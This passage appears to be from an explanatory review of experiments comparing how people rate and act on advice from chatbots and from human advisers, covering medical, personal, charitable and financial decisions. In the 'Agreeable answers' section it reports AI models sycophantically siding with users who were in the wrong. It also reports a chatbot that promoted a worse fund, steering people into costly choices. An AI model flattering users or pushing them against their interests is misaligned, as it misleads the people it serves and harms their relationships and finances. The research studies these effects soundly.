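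The effect of learning who wrote each text depended on which text people had liked. Among those who found out, each extra point by which they had rated ChatGPT's text above the expert's about doubled the odds of choosing the AI (odds ratio 1.99). Earlier ratings made no difference to the choice among people who were not told. This is strong evidence that people were applying what they had learned about who wrote the texts, because everyone had rated the texts blind and was randomly assigned to be told or not. Some may have just wanted their choice to match the rating they had given.

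People who had rated the two texts equally were about as likely to choose the AI whether or not they knew who had written them. Those who had preferred the expert's text became less likely to choose the AI after learning who wrote each text. Familiarity with AI is therefore not enough to make people choose it, and a disappointing answer can make them less likely to, much as seeing a formula's mistakes did in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

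Most people chose the human even after a good experience with the AI. The published figures imply that someone who had rated the two texts equally had about a 23% chance of choosing the AI, and that a person would have to rate ChatGPT's text about 1.75 points above the expert's, on a seven-point scale, to reach an even chance. On average, participants rated ChatGPT's text only 0.41 points higher. They had seen just one text from each author, though, and it would be reasonable to want more evidence before trusting an AI with a different problem.

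Writing advice first may also improve people's opinion of a chatbot. In Study 4 of *Me vs. the machine?*, people who wrote their own dating advice first rated the quality of ChatGPT's openly labelled answer higher than people who read it first (5.74 against 5.46 out of 7). The evidence is weak (p = 0.035), and ratings of effectiveness and authenticity did not differ significantly. Osborne and Bailey did not ask these people whom they would consult next time.

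### Has wider use changed the choice?

Many more people have used chatbots since Böhm and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, but there is only indirect evidence on whether this has made people more willing to choose chatbots as advisers. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI, with 76,142 participants. The average response was slightly negative (d = −0.21), but this aversion had weakened over time, particularly in people's rational evaluations of AI. Studies with more realistic methods also found less aversion, so hypothetical choices may exaggerate people's reluctance to use AI.

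Reviews published in 2026 still find a preference for humans. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 468 effect sizes from 95 articles with 82,751 participants and reports that customers on average respond less favourably to AI agents. *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) finds that customers tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones.

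These findings may not reflect current opinion, even though they were published recently. A meta-analysis combines new experiments with older ones, so its pooled average would change only slowly if people had become much more willing to use chatbots in the past two years. Both reviews also concern companies' customers, and a shopper who dislikes an automated service agent may still be happy to ask ChatGPT about a rash.

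Comparing separate experiments doesn't reveal a trend either. In Böhm and colleagues' experiment, the AI's share was 23% among people who did not learn who had written the earlier texts. In the later ethics experiment, it was 27.4%. The first group was choosing an adviser on public problems and the second on personal dilemmas, so the difference can't be attributed to the passage of time. A clearer test would be to ask a similar sample Osborne and Bailey's ten questions today, in the same words, and record how often each person already uses a chatbot for advice.

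## Is the advice people prefer more accurate, and does it change what they do?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers asked people which text they preferred, how much they trusted it or whom they would rather consult. They didn't measure whether the advice was sound or whether people acted on it, and a chatbot's advice helps people only if both are true. When specialists checked the content of medical answers, the models did well on some questions and made serious mistakes on others, such as those about drug treatment. Readers who can't spot these mistakes may rate a bad answer as highly as a good one.

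### Medical answers that doctors doubted

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients. GPT-3 answered the same questions, and four practising physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). The researchers classed 56% of them as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then took 30 answers from each group, plus 30 by HealthTap's doctors, and ran three experiments with about 100 people each.

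In the second experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one unlabelled answer apiece. They imagined being the patient when they rated whether they would follow the advice. The average ratings were:

| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
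| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated GPT-3's low-accuracy answers at least as highly as the doctors' on every measure, although none of the differences was statistically significant. They rated GPT-3's high-accuracy answers above its low-accuracy ones, but the difference in trust was small (d of about 0.2). Judging answers by how trustworthy they seemed would therefore have given readers little protection against bad ones.

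Length can't explain these ratings, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, but clarity might. Readers rated the doctors' answers 3.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding, against about 4.5 for both kinds of GPT-3 answer. For example, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining in terse notes that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied in one fluent sentence that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A layperson can tell that GPT-3's answer is easier to read, but not that the surgery is the wrong treatment.

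The "low accuracy" group, however, could include answers that no physician had rejected, because one "yes" and three "maybes" were enough to put an answer there. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. Three of them rated the HealthTap doctors' answers too, and scored GPT-3's as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians, who didn't know who had written each answer, found no significant difference. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been about as good as the doctors', in which case readers were less mistaken than the paper's title implies.

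People's intention to seek care did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer, and nobody established which visits would have been unnecessary. This gives little support to the abstract's other warning, that people would seek unnecessary medical attention after reading low-accuracy answers. It is safer to conclude that lay ratings only weakly reflect experts' doubts. Newer models make fewer medical errors than GPT-3, so readers will see fewer bad answers, but that doesn't make readers any better at recognising them.

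### Agreeable answers

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer that an expert can check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice that goes wrong by telling people they are right when they are not.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, and the labels on the paper's graph suggest this means 48 percentage points. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the person in 51% of cases on average.

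Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such answers affect readers. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four of these quarrels and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had set up the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much the agreeable advice changed people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

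| | First experiment, imagined quarrel (804 people) | Second experiment, imagined quarrel (801 people) | Third experiment, real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

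People therefore gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the agreeable one. Writing a message is closer to action than answering a survey question, but nobody sent these messages.

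Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, the advice affected people more when they thought its author was objective. Discounting the praise as flattery would have made participants less easily swayed, but they mostly didn't see it that way.

#### Were the agreeable answers wrong?

Maier and colleagues object to the comparison between models and humans because the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where arguing is the norm. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say the human answers to the general questions were top-voted Reddit comments and advice by professional columnists. The r/AmITheAsshole comparison has another problem, because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer, which fixed the human endorsement rate at zero before they tested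 any model.

The objection probably affects how large the gap is more than whether there is one. Cheng and colleagues got similar results on the forum posts when they used the judgements of online workers instead. In the donation chats that Maier and colleagues studied, the human advisers weren't Reddit users looking for an argument, and ChatGPT still affirmed people's plans far more often than the advisers did. The advisers openly challenged the other person's plan in only 3% of conversations, and ChatGPT never did. The difference arose because the advisers were often neutral, which is easy for someone who writes very little.

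The three experiments don't depend on the Reddit comparison in the same way, since they compared two kinds of AI reply. But they still depend on a judgment of who was right. The forum supplied that judgment for the imagined quarrels. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, so a chatbot that disapproved of everyone would have been unfair to some people. The researchers also didn't include a neutral reply for comparison, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. So the difference between the groups could come partly from disapproval making people more apologetic.

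Even with these limits, the experiments are good evidence that a high rating doesn't show that personal advice is good. People who rated the agreeable reply more highly would presumably have done so whether or not they deserved its support.

#### A label that changed ratings but not intentions

In the second experiment, the researchers also told half the participants that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had, though an AI had written every reply. The human label raised the rated quality by 0.64 points and the intention to ask the same source again by 0.67. It had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship.

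Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how susceptible people were to an AI's flattery whether or not they knew it came from an AI. They conclude that people who know the source remain just as susceptible, which is too strong because the result doesn't rule out a small difference. The finding still fits earlier evidence from Böhm and colleagues that labels affect what readers think of an author more than what they do with the advice.

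### Splitting £97 with a charity

Participants give up nothing when they rate advice or say what they intend to do. Maier and colleagues therefore entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, promising to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some people discussed the donation with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

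The final sample of 572 includes the people who gave the advice. Only 423 made a donation decision: 144 after talking to ChatGPT, 150 after talking to a person and 129 without advice. Those who had an adviser also named a nonbinding amount before the chat.

People rated ChatGPT much more highly than the human advisers. They found it more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92), and its advice more convincing (d = 0.91) and of higher quality (d = 0.89). Their average donations were:

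| | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from ChatGPT | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Advice from a person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| No advice | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The paper's full title says that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", but the evidence for that is uneven. The published tests imply that people advised by ChatGPT could have given anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more than people without advice, and £10 is a third of the average donation in the group without advice. The Bayes factor in favour of no difference is only 2.37 for this comparison. It is higher, at 5.21, for the comparison between the two kinds of advice, though a gap of several pounds is still possible there.

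Most people seem to have made up their minds before the chat. The amount they first named accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. Naming an amount may itself have made them less willing to change it, since many people like to appear consistent.

#### The same recommendation from both advisers

Donations may have been similar because ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended similar amounts, which should have about the same effect however people rate the advisers. ChatGPT suggested a specific amount in 63.9% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 33.3%. When they did, the average was £36.70 from ChatGPT and £35.90 from the human advisers.

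When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation it moved towards what the other person already had in mind. Maier and colleagues conclude that a model's answers to isolated questions are a poor guide to the advice it gives in conversation. The experiment is therefore also a weak test of whether highly rated advice has more influence, because ChatGPT used little of the influence it might have had.

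#### The human advisers

The human advisers were other participants, who had no reason to know anything about malaria nets. They wrote about an eighth as much as ChatGPT, even though their conversations lasted longer (5.2 minutes against 4.1). The ratings therefore don't show how ChatGPT would compare with a friend or someone who works for a charity. Using such weak advisers matters less for the donation result. If anything, it makes that result more surprising, because such a large difference in effort and information didn't clearly affect how much people gave.

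Only 64% of the people who talked to a human adviser believed that the adviser was human, although the researchers had promised that the study involved no deception. Among the advisers, 60% believed that they were talking to a human. If people think less of advice they attribute to a machine, the advisees' doubts would have lowered the human advisers' ratings.

Maier and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who believed that their adviser was human, and the main results held. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an adviser who wrote more naturally or tried harder was probably also more believable. Some other results did not hold. For example, people in the full sample said that ChatGPT had changed their minds slightly more than a person had (d = 0.27, p = 0.048), but this difference was not significant in the smaller group.

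### Advisers that push one choice

People often choose the option an adviser argues for. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every possible case. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that the study had 3,700 participants and that the drop was from 64% to 34%.

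The participants had good reason to choose carefully because better decisions earned them more money (University of Bayreuth, 2026). They could also have worked out the right answer. The chatbot influenced them just as strongly when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. Evidently, warning readers about motives doesn't make them check the arithmetic, and neither does warning them about authorship.

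Greubel and colleagues also tested human advisers, whom they paid according to results. These advisers moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot did, even though people say they prefer human financial advice. In the donation study, however, the two kinds of adviser had similar effects. The results most likely differ because the chatbot in the fund experiment had instructions to argue for one option, whereas ChatGPT in the donation chats mostly went along with the user.

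Earlier experiments differ on whether AI or human advice has more influence. According to Maier and colleagues, *Corrupted by algorithms?* (Leib and colleagues, 2024) found that advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, the source of advice affected how responsible people seemed for selfish behaviour, but not whether others would pay to punish them. In Babin and Chauhan's (2026) economic games, however, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. Leib's and Babin's experiments used one-way messages, so the adviser couldn't adapt to the person as ChatGPT did.

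#### Preferring a human and using both

Experiments at City St George's, University of London, measured people's preference for investment advice separately from their use of it. In November 2026 the university's researchers reported that people preferred human advisers but that human and AI advice changed their investments about equally. Earlier work there by Constanza Musso asked the same question, and participants in Musso (2023) slightly preferred human advice. Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* covers two studies with 716 people, whose investments affected their pay.

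People preferred the human adviser in this study, whereas in the donation study they rated the AI far higher. In both studies, the adviser's identity made little difference to what people did with their money. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because no single bias for or against AI would produce both.

Equal influence is desirable only if the advice is equally good. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) describes a comparison between general-purpose models and professional advisers. Most of the models recommended more cautious portfolios, but these did little to reduce long-term volatility. Over 20 years, following them could cost an investor as much as £42,000 in lost returns on each £100,000 invested. However, the human advisers' fees wiped out much of their advantage. A client choosing between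 the two would need to compare returns after fees, which trust ratings and measures of influence don't include.

#### Doctors consulting specialists

Expertise may help people judge advice by its content. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news report, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates, whatever source they believed the advice had come from.

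Here ratings and decisions agree, unlike in the investment and donation studies. Physicians can check a colleague's recommendation in ways patients can't, so they have less need to rely on the label. But the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study rated GPT-3 lower when they knew it was the author, so medical training doesn't always remove the effect. Equal adoption rates also don't show that the patients would have done equally well.

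Lay people also respond to the quality of advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. Lay people can notice a weak argument by reading it, but when the explanation is fluent, it is harder for them to tell that the advice recommends the wrong operation or the more expensive of two funds.

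### Two or three weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice in their own lives. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back to report what they had done.

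Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot gave advice without being instructed to. Since so many people said they followed a chatbot's advice about a hobby, some were probably being polite or counting things they would have done anyway. The gap of 16 percentage points between the groups is therefore better evidence of influence than the 75.6% alone.

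Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. People were also no less likely to follow it when the suggested action was more consequential, harder to reverse or more time-consuming. The study included little harmful advice, because software screened every message and replaced the dangerous ones. A later check found that only 0.09% of the messages were potentially harmful. The results therefore show how willing people were to act on mostly sensible advice, but not how they would respond to a model that was badly wrong.

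The eight versions of the advice chatbot differed in whether the researchers had asked for safety, for specific actions and for personalised advice. Only personalisation reliably affected whether people followed the advice. They did so 77.7% of the time when the model had their personal details and 73.6% when it did not. Sycophancy overall was not clearly related to following advice, although people were more likely to follow a model that flattered them or sought their approval. That last result is exploratory, and people who seek compliments may also be more inclined to take advice.

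#### Following advice without feeling better

People who received advice on a problem ended up no happier than a control group who chatted about hobbies. Right after the conversation, they scored slightly lower on well-being, which is unsurprising after 20 minutes discussing something unpleasant. By the follow-up, the difference on a combined score had shrunk to −0.02, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.04. An interval this narrow makes a substantial benefit unlikely, so the result is stronger evidence of no effect than the donation study provides.

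People who said they had followed the advice reported more improvement than people who had not, and rated how much it had helped them about one point higher on a five-point scale. But these differences were just as large among people who received advice about their hobbies. The most likely explanation is that motivated or cheerful people both follow advice and feel better. Without the hobby group for comparison, a researcher might have credited the improvement to GPT-4o.

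The study had no group that talked to a human adviser and no group that talked to no one, so we can't tell whether people would have felt better after talking to a friend, or worse if they had kept the problem to themselves. It also measured general well-being, which can miss the specific benefits of advice. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about asking for a pay rise, for example, may get the rise but report the same mood on a questionnaire.

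#### Investors' actual trades

Records of people's actions avoid the problem of polite answers. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) linked the questions that American investors asked an AI assistant to their later trades. A wealth management platform introduced the assistant, which runs on ChatGPT and Gemini, in November 2024. Investors adopted it at different times, so Baldinger could compare portfolio changes among those who had started using it with changes among those who had not.

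Adoption raised investment in index funds, relative to individual shares, by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced "return loss", the expected return an investor gives up by holding too few different assets for the risk taken. The reduction averaged 0.43 percentage points overall and 1.01 points for the least diversified investors. This is the best evidence that acting on a model's advice can leave people better off, though the standard advice on this subject is well known and easy to give.

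But investors chose when to start using the assistant. Some may have started because they had just decided to sort out a neglected portfolio, and would have bought index funds anyway. Return loss is also calculated from expected returns, so it doesn't measure what these investors earned. Without a group that consulted human advisers, the study can't show which kind of advice would have helped them more.

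### Which measures agree?

Placing ratings beside actions shows a fairly consistent difference between changing who gives the advice and changing what it says.

| What differed | Effect on ratings or preference | Effect on intentions or actions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or another participant (Maier and colleagues) | ChatGPT rated much higher | No significant difference in donations |
| AI or human investment adviser (City St George's) | People preferred humans | Both moved investments about equally |
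| AI or human label on a reply about a quarrel (Cheng and colleagues) | Human label rated higher | No significant difference in willingness to repair the relationship |
| Agreeable or disapproving reply (Cheng and colleagues) | Agreeable reply rated higher | People less willing to repair the relationship |
| Chatbot promoting the better or worse fund (Greubel and colleagues) | No comparison of ratings | Choices moved strongly towards the promoted fund |

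In the first three rows, people's opinion of the adviser changed without a clear change in what they did or meant to do. In the last two, the content of the advice changed and so did people's decisions. This pattern has exceptions. Human advisers had less effect than the chatbot in the fund experiment, and Reis and colleagues found that people were less willing to follow medical advice they believed AI had helped to write. But the pattern explains how a chatbot can be trusted far more and still have no more influence than a stranger who recommends the same amount.

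People's ratings of advice match their intentions better than their behaviour, partly because they give their ratings and intentions in the same questionnaire. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, advice rated higher for quality also made people keener to return. Shekar and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern, with significant differences in trust but not in the intention to follow the advice. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, people who said after the conversation that they meant to follow the advice were more likely to report having done so, but both the intention and the action were self-reported.

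Outcomes are the hardest to predict from the other measures. Most people in Luettgau and colleagues' study followed the advice and gained no lasting well-being from it. The investors in Baldinger's study changed their portfolios and probably benefited, while many participants in the fund experiment followed a chatbot's advice and made a choice that cost them money. Whether following the advice helped depended on whether the advice was right, which lay people's ratings only weakly predict.
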